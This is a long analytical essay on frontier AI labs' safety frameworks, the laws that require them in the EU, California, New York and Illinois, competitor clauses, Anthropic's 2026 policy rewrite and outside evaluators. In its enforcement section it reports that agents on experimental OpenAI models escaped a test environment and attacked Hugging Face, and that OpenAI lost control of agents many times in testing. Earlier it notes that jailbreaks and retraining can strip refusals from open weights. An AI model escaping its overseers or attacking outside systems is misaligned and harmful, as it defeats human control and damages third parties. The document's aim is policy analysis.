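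The security half of ASL-3 is meant to keep Anthropic's model weights from being stolen, because a thief could use the model without its filters. An open-weight release gives everyone that ability, so an open-weight developer can't copy ASL-3 and stay open. It can still run the same tests and keep a model closed if the results are bad, but then it gives up the open model it set out to make.

Some weaker measures remain in place after a user downloads a model's weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, which OpenAI lists among its precautions for o3, or train the model to refuse. But refusal training fails against many jailbreaks even when the developer controls the model, and a user with the weights can retrain the model to comply. Removing the data is more promising because the model never learns the material, although a user who has the material can train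 the model on it.

There is little sign that the main open-weight developers adopted anything as strong as the closed labs' filters. In 2025 AI Lab Watch judged that companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were doing "basically nothing on safety". AI Lab Watch is a severe critic and the claim is sweeping, but at the end of that year DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published a framework that METR recognised. The obstacle for these developers is that Anthropic's main safeguard doesn't fit the way they release models, and a stronger model at Anthropic would not have changed that.

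Open models also limit how long the closed labs' filters can protect people. If the best open models stay less than a year behind, someone who can't get dangerous help from Claude or ChatGPT may only have to wait for an open model that can help. The delay is still useful if governments and companies use it to patch software, screen DNA orders and prepare for outbreaks.

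## Laws that require safety frameworks: the EU, California, New York and Illinois

A lab can't force its rivals to follow its example, but a government can fine them if they don't. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make safety frameworks, which had been voluntary, close to a legal duty. If these laws work, a careful lab has less need to influence its rivals by competing with them. The usual reply is that the laws exist only because frontier labs had already shown that frameworks were workable.

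### What the laws require

The EU AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe, wherever the companies are based. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce severe risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance some other way. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for managing risk, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The safety and security chapter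 also requires a report on each model and, in most cases, outside testing.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires a large developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to a summary by CalMatters. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million. The dangers the law covers include a model killing or seriously injuring at least 50 people, doing more than $1 billion of damage, or escaping its developer's control, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers must publish reports on their models and that the law protects whistleblowers.

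New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before California passed SB 53, but Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it until December 2025, after negotiating changes that made it similar to California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, 2026) gives the RAISE Act's start date.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10²⁵ calculations | 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Much the same as California |
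| Framework | Sent to the AI Office by companies that sign the Code | Published and followed | Published and followed |
| Deadline for reporting most incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

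Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires an annual independent audit, which is a big step because only Anthropic and G42 had firmly promised anything similar.

### Auditors in California and a federal bill

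Earlier California proposals included third-party audits and a "kill switch" for shutting down certain models, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*, but SB 53 includes neither.

In September 2026, California followed with two laws on AI auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of them, saying that the industry can't be left to "grade its own homework". AB 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law to register with the state from 2029. Auditors can't audit their own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company in the past 12 months. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved auditors, called independent verification organisations.

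Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, which gives companies some reason to pay for one. Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered officials to speed up parts of the timetable by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen the state's existing safety laws.

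The federal FRONTIER Act would go much further. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. Like SB 53, it starts at 10²⁶ calculations. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents.
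- A developer with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a framework, with a compliance audit every year.
- A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending would also have a licensed verification organisation continuously assessing whether its safeguards were good enough.

Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. The middle tier would cover a company that spends billions on models but sells little, a type of company California's revenue test doesn't cover.

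The bill has not become law. In September it was still with House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The main dispute is over its limits on the states. As introduced, it would have stopped them from imposing their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers, which would have overridden the core of the three state laws. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline under which stricter state laws would survive (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, so her version has better prospects in the new session, though she will have to reintroduce it.

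### What changed at the labs

xAI seems to have responded to the legal deadlines. Its framework was a draft from February 2025 until August, when it published a final version. At the end of July it had agreed to sign the EU Code's safety and security chapter, while rejecting the other two, and the EU's duties began on 2 August. xAI published another version on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. More than two years of Anthropic's example had produced nothing so punctual. But the final framework was weaker than the draft it replaced.

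xAI has also sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data and then Colorado over its AI Act, as Simpson explains in *xAI v. Bonta*. Colorado replaced that Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). A legal duty therefore depends on the legislature's willingness to defend it.

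Meta refused to sign any of the EU Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The law probably influenced the update Meta made to its framework by mid-2026, but Meta is a much weaker example of the law's influence than xAI because it had finished its first version before the Seoul deadline.

Mistral, which trails the frontier, had never published the safety framework it promised in Seoul when it signed all three chapters of the EU Code. It signed even though its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that same month in asking for a two-year pause in the AI Act. Signing committed Mistral to giving the AI Office such a framework, but the Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where necessary. A company could therefore comply while disclosing little to the public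 or other labs.

The companies' filings in California are equally hard to compare. Large developers send the state's emergency services office summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, along with any incident reports, and the office keeps these confidential. An analysis by the California Legislature says that the office must publish an anonymised summary of incidents each year from 1 January 2027, but this won't show outsiders which lab reported what.

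The law also changed which risks Anthropic's formal commitments cover. In December 2025, Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and other regulations. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company still describes as voluntary, has no thresholds for cyberattacks or manipulation. The new framework's list closely matches the risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. Anthropic had already studied cyberattacks for years, but regulation seems to have added manipulation to its formal commitments, which no rival's example had done.

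### Enforcement so far

The first big test of California's SB 53 came in July 2026, when agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the attack, and that State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the decision to pass a narrower law a mistake. Part of the problem is probably the law's definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a developer has to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition.

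California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) says the state was monitoring the whole industry's compliance with its laws. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

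Bonta brought the case under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 may still matter, since a business that breaks another law can be liable for unfair competition. But he can seek more under the older laws. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices, which could cost it far more than a $1 million fine. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem "identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

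The same month, four nonprofits made a broader case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). They had little choice but to rely on unfair competition law too, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53.

No company appears to have been fined under SB 53 in the law's first eleven months. New York's law has not taken effect, and the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since August 2026. So far the laws have changed behaviour mostly by setting deadlines, much as the Seoul commitments did, although companies now also risk being fined.

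### Where the laws got their ideas

The labs' defenders have a good case that the labs' own safety frameworks influenced the form of these laws. The EU Code and SB 53 both regulate a company mainly through its own framework, and the contents they require resemble those of the frameworks labs had already written. Legislators could ask for such a document knowing that several companies had produced one. Without those examples, they might have asked for something vaguer or prescribed particular tests that would soon have been out of date.

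The claim that there would have been no laws at all is much weaker. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before any lab had published a safety framework. Negotiators agreed on duties for the most capable models in early December 2023, when Anthropic's policy was the only framework of its kind. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce severe risks, but it doesn't mention frameworks. Independent experts, many of them academics, added those in the Code they wrote afterwards. Europe was going to regulate these models anyway, but the labs' example affected how it did so.

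People outside the labs also shaped California's law. Newsom vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and asked a group of experts what to do instead. Its three leaders came from Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes how Wiener rewrote SB 53 around the group's report, which stressed transparency. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) agrees that the law adopted key elements of the report. Three advocacy groups, none of which builds models, sponsored SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the expert group's leaders, later co-wrote *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which argues that California's implementation of SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere.

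METR influenced the laws less directly but earlier. Legislators drew on company frameworks that began with METR's proposal, which also included the kind of outside check that Illinois now requires. Other parts of the laws, such as incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent audits, did not originate with AI labs. Aviation and finance had them decades earlier, and California's rules on auditors' conflicts of interest resemble those for accountants.

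Governments also copied each other, and none needed a frontier model to influence the next. Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, and New York moved its law closer to California's. A Utah bill used the same thresholds of 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill died after the White House declared itself "categorically opposed". The bill's author told a December panel that he would bring it back (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

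### What the companies lobbied for

A frontier lab might also help by telling legislators that a rule is workable when the rest of the industry says it isn't. Anthropic has done this, though not always enthusiastically. In 2024 it asked for changes to SB 1047 and, after Wiener made some of them, told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it.

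Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It is the only frontier developer that a California State Assembly analysis lists among the bill's supporters, who also include civil society groups and unions. Two trade groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed the bill. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, said it would oppose the bill unless it was amended. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that had signed the EU Code, or had agreed to federal testing, as complying with California's rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the tech industry weakened the final law.

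Anthropic's support probably helped, because it was awkward for trade groups to claim that the rules were unworkable when one of the affected companies wanted them. But Anthropic didn't have the leading model, since OpenAI's GPT-5 models led Epoch AI's index that month. Newsom had also already received a report from his own experts that supported the same approach. If Anthropic had been decisive, the audits would have been more likely to survive, since it had already promised to have outsiders review its compliance.

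Time reported in 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to keep general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google later signed the whole Code, though Google warned that the rules could slow European AI.

The companies split differently over New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported it by the time Governor Hochul signed it, while the AI Alliance, an industry group that Meta co-founded, campaigned against it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was meanwhile funding a political group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the assemblyman who wrote the bill. A company risks little by supporting a law that is already likely to pass, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies wanted earlier.

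### Who escapes, and the reward for vague promises

A law has the most power over companies that sell or have offices where it applies. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights can reach European and American users without doing either. Thresholds based on computing power can also miss efficient developers. By DeepSeek's published figures, training its V3 model took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, roughly a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of Europe's. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds by rule but not lower them. An American lab's example hasn't led DeepSeek to publish a framework either, so legislation and leading by example are both limited here.

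SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks, because they can be fined for breaking them. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. They add that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation.

SB 53 holds a company to the framework it wrote, so ambiguous wording helps the company. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI treated the model as "High" risk for hacking, and its framework seemed to require those safeguards at that level. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only when a model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

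Anthropic's use of two documents is another way to limit the risk. Anthropic presents the Frontier Compliance Framework as the one that satisfies the law, so it can make its voluntary policy more ambitious, or rewrite it, with less fear of a fine. That may be better than a single document with modest commitments, but it leaves the most ambitious commitments the hardest to enforce.

A government can give companies less reason to write vague frameworks by specifying what a framework must contain. The EU Code does this in some detail, and the FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to set minimum requirements. But the bill's standard for the largest developers is loose. Their safeguards would only have to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company with a very profitable model could argue for accepting substantial danger.

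## Weakened commitments: competitor clauses and Anthropic's 2026 policy rewrite

Labs that copy each other's safeguards may also copy each other's reasons for dropping them. A race to the top requires a careful lab to keep up with its rivals while following stricter rules than they do, and those aims can conflict. Several developers have dealt with this by adding to their safety frameworks a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if rivals lack comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and gave up the central promise of its 2023 policy, which was to stop if its safeguards weren't ready.

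### How one lab's weak safeguards spread

Competitor clauses rely on the idea of marginal risk, the danger that one more model adds to existing risk. Suppose three labs each sell a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. Lab A has 30% of the users, lab B has 10% and lab C has 60%. A and C filter out dangerous answers, but B doesn't.

1. A's managers reason that an attacker can already go to B, so A's filter protects hardly anyone. They switch it off.
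2. C's managers now see two rivals without filters. They cite both and switch off their own.
3. B's managers had been thinking about adding a filter. They now have two good excuses not to.

If every attacker would have found B's model anyway, none of this makes much difference. But if attackers mostly use whichever product they already have, the share who can get dangerous help rises from 10% to 40%, and then to 100%, as the two larger labs adopt the standard of the smallest and least careful one.

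Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a London non-profit, doubt that labs can apply such clauses safely. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that A would first have to establish that B's model is dangerous and that B's safeguards are weaker. Anthropic couldn't say for certain whether its own model, Claude Opus 4, had passed a threshold, so it would struggle to judge another lab's model. B may also have safeguards that outsiders can't see.

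Even if A is right about B, attackers may not know about B's model or may find it hard to use, and some could do more harm with two models than with one. Other dangers grow with the number of unsafe models or the number of people using them. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, running both roughly doubles the risk.

A competitor clause of this kind applies only when the rival's model is dangerous too, so a lab can give others an excuse to relax their safeguards only if it is near the frontier, whether or not it leads. Anthropic's position therefore gives it some power to weaken other labs' safeguards as well as to strengthen them.

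### Who wrote a competitor clause first

Williams and colleagues found that at least six companies consider risk relative to competitors' models, though some do so only by implication.

| Company | Date | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023, broadened October 2024 | "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025, reworded September 2025 | "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols" |
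| Meta | February 2025 | Threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | "marginal capability uplift" over available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Uplift "in excess of other publicly available research or existing tools" |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" |

Anthropic's first competitor clause allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. The October 2024 version applied whenever another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

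OpenAI probably copied this clause. Its 2023 framework had no such clause, but its April 2025 revision, six months after Anthropic's, added a section on marginal risk with the same trigger, the same permission to lower safeguards and a similar duty to say so publicly. But OpenAI also required itself to confirm the rival's position rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

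When Anthropic broadened its clause, an OpenAI model topped Epoch AI's index. If OpenAI copied the clause, a looser rule spread from a near-frontier lab to the leader, as the safety framework may have in 2023.

The four clauses of February 2025 look less like copies. Google DeepMind's clause made its adoption of safeguards depend on the rest of the industry, a similar idea in quite different words. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon built the comparison into their definitions of danger. Under Meta's rule, a model doesn't reach the critical threshold if the same attack could happen without it, so a rival's careless release could keep Meta's safeguards from ever applying. All these companies faced the same competition, which could have led each of them to the idea separately.

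Williams and colleagues don't report any company using its clause. Legal liability may be one deterrent, since a company that recognised a danger, adopted safeguards against it and then dropped them can hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic used to describe its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this as a promise to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that wording and divided the safeguards into two groups. Some are Anthropic's own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do. The rest are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

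Anthropic's own plans can differ greatly from what it recommends for the industry. If a model could help a well-funded team create a weapon much worse than Covid-19, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 safeguards to a wider range of uses. It recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that even such a team couldn't get past the safeguards or steal the model. Meeting that standard would probably require RAND's Security Level 4, which is meant to stop states from stealing the weights.

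Anthropic also replaced its competitor clause with three commitments:

- If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The commitment lapses if it no longer has a significant lead.
- If every rival with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match or exceed them, and delay its own models until it can.
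- If one rival has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, it will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

"Highly capable" is a very high bar. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

Anthropic will most likely be close to several rivals, at least one of which has weaker safeguards, and neither promise to delay covers that position. The leading lab changes so often that Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence of a significant lead. A significant lead would make Anthropic's policy stricter, but it wouldn't by itself change what any other lab does.

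Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards applies regardless of how capable the rival's models are, so it commits the company to learn from labs behind the frontier. The leading labs have rarely done this.

In return for the weaker promises, Anthropic offered more disclosure. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and on any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the overall danger and explain why it thinks the benefits justify it. If part of the justification is that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, Anthropic must also compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to get governments to act. It has to bring in an outside reviewer only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information.

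The other addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to build a method for finding jailbreaks in its filters for chemical and biological weapons that was at least as good as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early, after comparing an automated system with reward schemes the company had run since April. The work seems useful, though Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

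### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the world depends on what all developers do. If one lab paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its "ability to do safety research". Anthropic said this situation hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

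Anthropic also concluded that its thresholds had not persuaded others to act. It admitted that its ambiguous test results made "a weak external case" for industry-wide action, and governments had moved slowly. The strictest safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have kept the policy's old structure by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would defeat the policy's purpose.

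In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI's Williams and Freund describe another reason. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had reached a high threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or to pause. Staff therefore had an incentive to conclude that the model hadn't reached it, which could mislead everyone else about the risk.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledged that the biggest change was moving away from the implied promise to pause. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken, argued that the highest security standards aren't currently possible, and thought sufficient regulation was unlikely.

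Karnofsky is right that a company shouldn't promise safeguards it can't build. But a promise to pause is meant for cases where the safeguards can't be built, so their difficulty doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped that promise. The security argument is also weaker than it seems, because RAND was describing Level 5 when it judged a standard "currently not possible". The next step in Anthropic's old policy was Level 4, which is now only a recommendation too. The case for the change therefore depends mostly on the disadvantages of falling behind.

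At the rate of progress Epoch AI measured up to 2026, a six-week pause would set a lab back less than two points on Epoch's index, much less than the gap between OpenAI and Google in mid-2026. A year's pause would set it back about 14 points, more than the gap between OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic could have promised short pauses without losing its place near the frontier, but its old policy set no limit on how long a pause might last.

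### Criticism and a partial defence

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have drawn far more public scrutiny. They also say a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger too high but goes ahead anyway won't have that effect.

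This is a serious challenge to Anthropic's argument for staying at the frontier. A lab needs a strong model for people to notice when it stops, but they will have heard the warning even if the lab then falls behind. But a lab can give such a warning only once or twice, and rivals might take its customers.

Some people also feel misled. Williams and Freund think the old competitor clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle, but that the company let people believe its promise to pause was binding. They report that Karnofsky's critics also object that the old commitment was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. The old policy's wording partly supports both sides, since it made a plain public commitment but included an exception elsewhere in the document.

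Williams and Freund also argue that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation. They suggest several commitments it could have made on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability.

The complaint about regulation has weakened since then. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026), Anthropic's October roadmap promised a policy framework on the pace of AI research. In November its chief executive outlined a federal law that would require risk assessments and testing, and limit how fast AI could improve itself.

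Williams and Freund eventually took a more positive view. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it was better for the company to admit this than to keep the promise and then use the competitor clause to escape it. They also valued the Risk Reports, because a model can be dangerous inside a company before its release. Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place.

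Their defence is fair about Anthropic's honesty but does little to support the argument for a race to the top. Anthropic's 2023 policy was persuasive because a serious developer had agreed to stop under set conditions. By 2026 Anthropic had withdrawn that agreement because it wanted to remain a serious developer.

Amodei (2026) partly concedes this in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that the race to the top "works better if you are the leading company", but that being ahead also speeds up the field. He adds in a footnote that it still works to some extent for a lab that isn't leading. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Anthropic draws others into racing on capability as well as safety, and could spread its practices from second place. Staying second would reduce the harm from pushing the frontier, but a lab in that position has much the same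 reason to fear falling further back.

### The revisions up to July 2026

Anthropic has since revised the policy four times. In April, it clarified in version 3.1 that it might pause even when none of its three competitor commitments applied. Anthropic now writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" in such cases. This answers the charge that it had ruled out pausing, but doesn't commit it to doing so.

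Version 3.2 strengthened oversight by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, to request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. Version 3.3 mainly rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.

Version 3.4, in July, was more mixed. Anthropic must now disclose the existence of every redaction in a public Risk Report, but it need only give fully unredacted copies to 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The new version also clarified the threshold for automated AI research, which defines a highly capable model. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation. It would not count if AI tools only kept progress steady when it would otherwise have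 slowed sharply. Anthropic reasons that steady progress needn't lead to an explosion. But the same threshold triggers its promises to delay and its duty to get an outside review, so both may now apply later than readers had expected.

### Which labs followed the rewrite

If Anthropic has as much influence as it believes, other companies should have imitated version 3.0. Williams and Freund hoped they would copy the Risk Reports and Roadmap, but worried they would copy only the weaker promises.

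OpenAI seems to have moved towards the additions. According to Williams and Freund, no other frontier company in spring 2026 explained its decisions to go ahead in the structured way Anthropic did. By the end of the year, thezvi was praising risk reports from OpenAI, and occasionally from Google, as well as Anthropic's. In September OpenAI also said it would regularly publish reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and released the first six.

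But OpenAI had other reasons to disclose more. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, its September announcement followed the Hugging Face attack and press reports of incidents that OpenAI had not made public. OpenAI's reports also cover individual incidents, whereas Anthropic's assess the company's risks as a whole. Williams and Freund note that the contents of a Risk Report broadly match what companies are already expected to tell officials under California's law and the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic may have shown its rivals a good format for publishing information that they had to prepare anyway.

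OpenAI did not copy the removals, at least in the first six months or so. In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still described a framework under which OpenAI would delay a model or add safeguards until it had reduced an unacceptable risk. OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements. In September, it found that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that this required stronger safeguards. OpenAI's rules still linked a threshold to a set of protections, as Anthropic's had in 2023.

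OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company was applying tougher safeguards as it scaled up the later stages of training, and had stopped one kind of training for two weeks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*, it also introduced monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The best evidence of Anthropic's influence will be whether the rewritten framework keeps OpenAI's limits on development and whether it keeps, changes or drops the competitor clause.

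Google DeepMind may have influenced Anthropic instead. A year before version 3.0, it wrote that its own safeguards might depend on what the rest of the field did. In September 2025 it described its security levels as recommendations that would be effective only if "the entire frontier AI field applies them". Anthropic's separation of its own plans from its advice to the industry resembles this approach. Anthropic's announcement mentions Google DeepMind only as an adopter of the original policy, so Anthropic may well have reached the same position independently, though later.

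Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are harder to classify because each already had wording in 2025 that let it take other companies' models into account, so it had less need for a new excuse. xAI weakened its framework in August 2025, and SaferAI's researchers found that some of Google DeepMind's commitments had also weakened, both well before Anthropic's rewrite. It is unclear whether any of these companies has adopted the Roadmap or the promise to match a rival's better safeguards.

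There is some evidence that other labs adopted Anthropic's additions, though laws and incidents could plausibly have led them all to make the same changes. There is no clear case of a lab copying the removals. This is better than Williams and Freund feared, but it is a poor test of what labs would do in a year without an incident like the Hugging Face attack, which gave OpenAI a strong reason to tighten its rules just when Anthropic had given it an excuse to loosen them.

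In late November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one by six weeks, to move staff to safety work and improve security. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly and said the training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. The announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when investors had good reason to want new products. Anthropic's policy did not require the pause, but the company can end it at any time.

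## Outside evaluators inside the labs, autumn 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei offered to let independent assessors work inside Anthropic, which would give up some of the company's control over how much of its conduct it reveals. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators like these have nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI had taken three months to follow Anthropic's scaling policy with its own, so its same-day promise looks like the race to the top working unusually well.

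But the evaluators build no frontier models, and some of them had already worked inside both companies before Amodei made his pledge.

### Testing from outside

METR's first assessments covered GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. METR takes no payment for this work, though companies let it use their models free. OpenAI says it has supported outside testing since GPT-4. In answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said it had given early versions of o3, and the versions it was considering for release, to the American and British government institutes, METR, Pattern Labs and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers.

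The government institutes got access by agreement. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the American institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test new models before and after release. The British institute had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American government announced both agreements together, so neither company was obviously following the other.

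METR has also tested models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family without their developers' involvement, which is possible because the weights are public. A lab that keeps its weights private can refuse testing or set conditions. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published results. METR wrote that it had changed no conclusions at their request. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that rested on private information, and METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust oversight.

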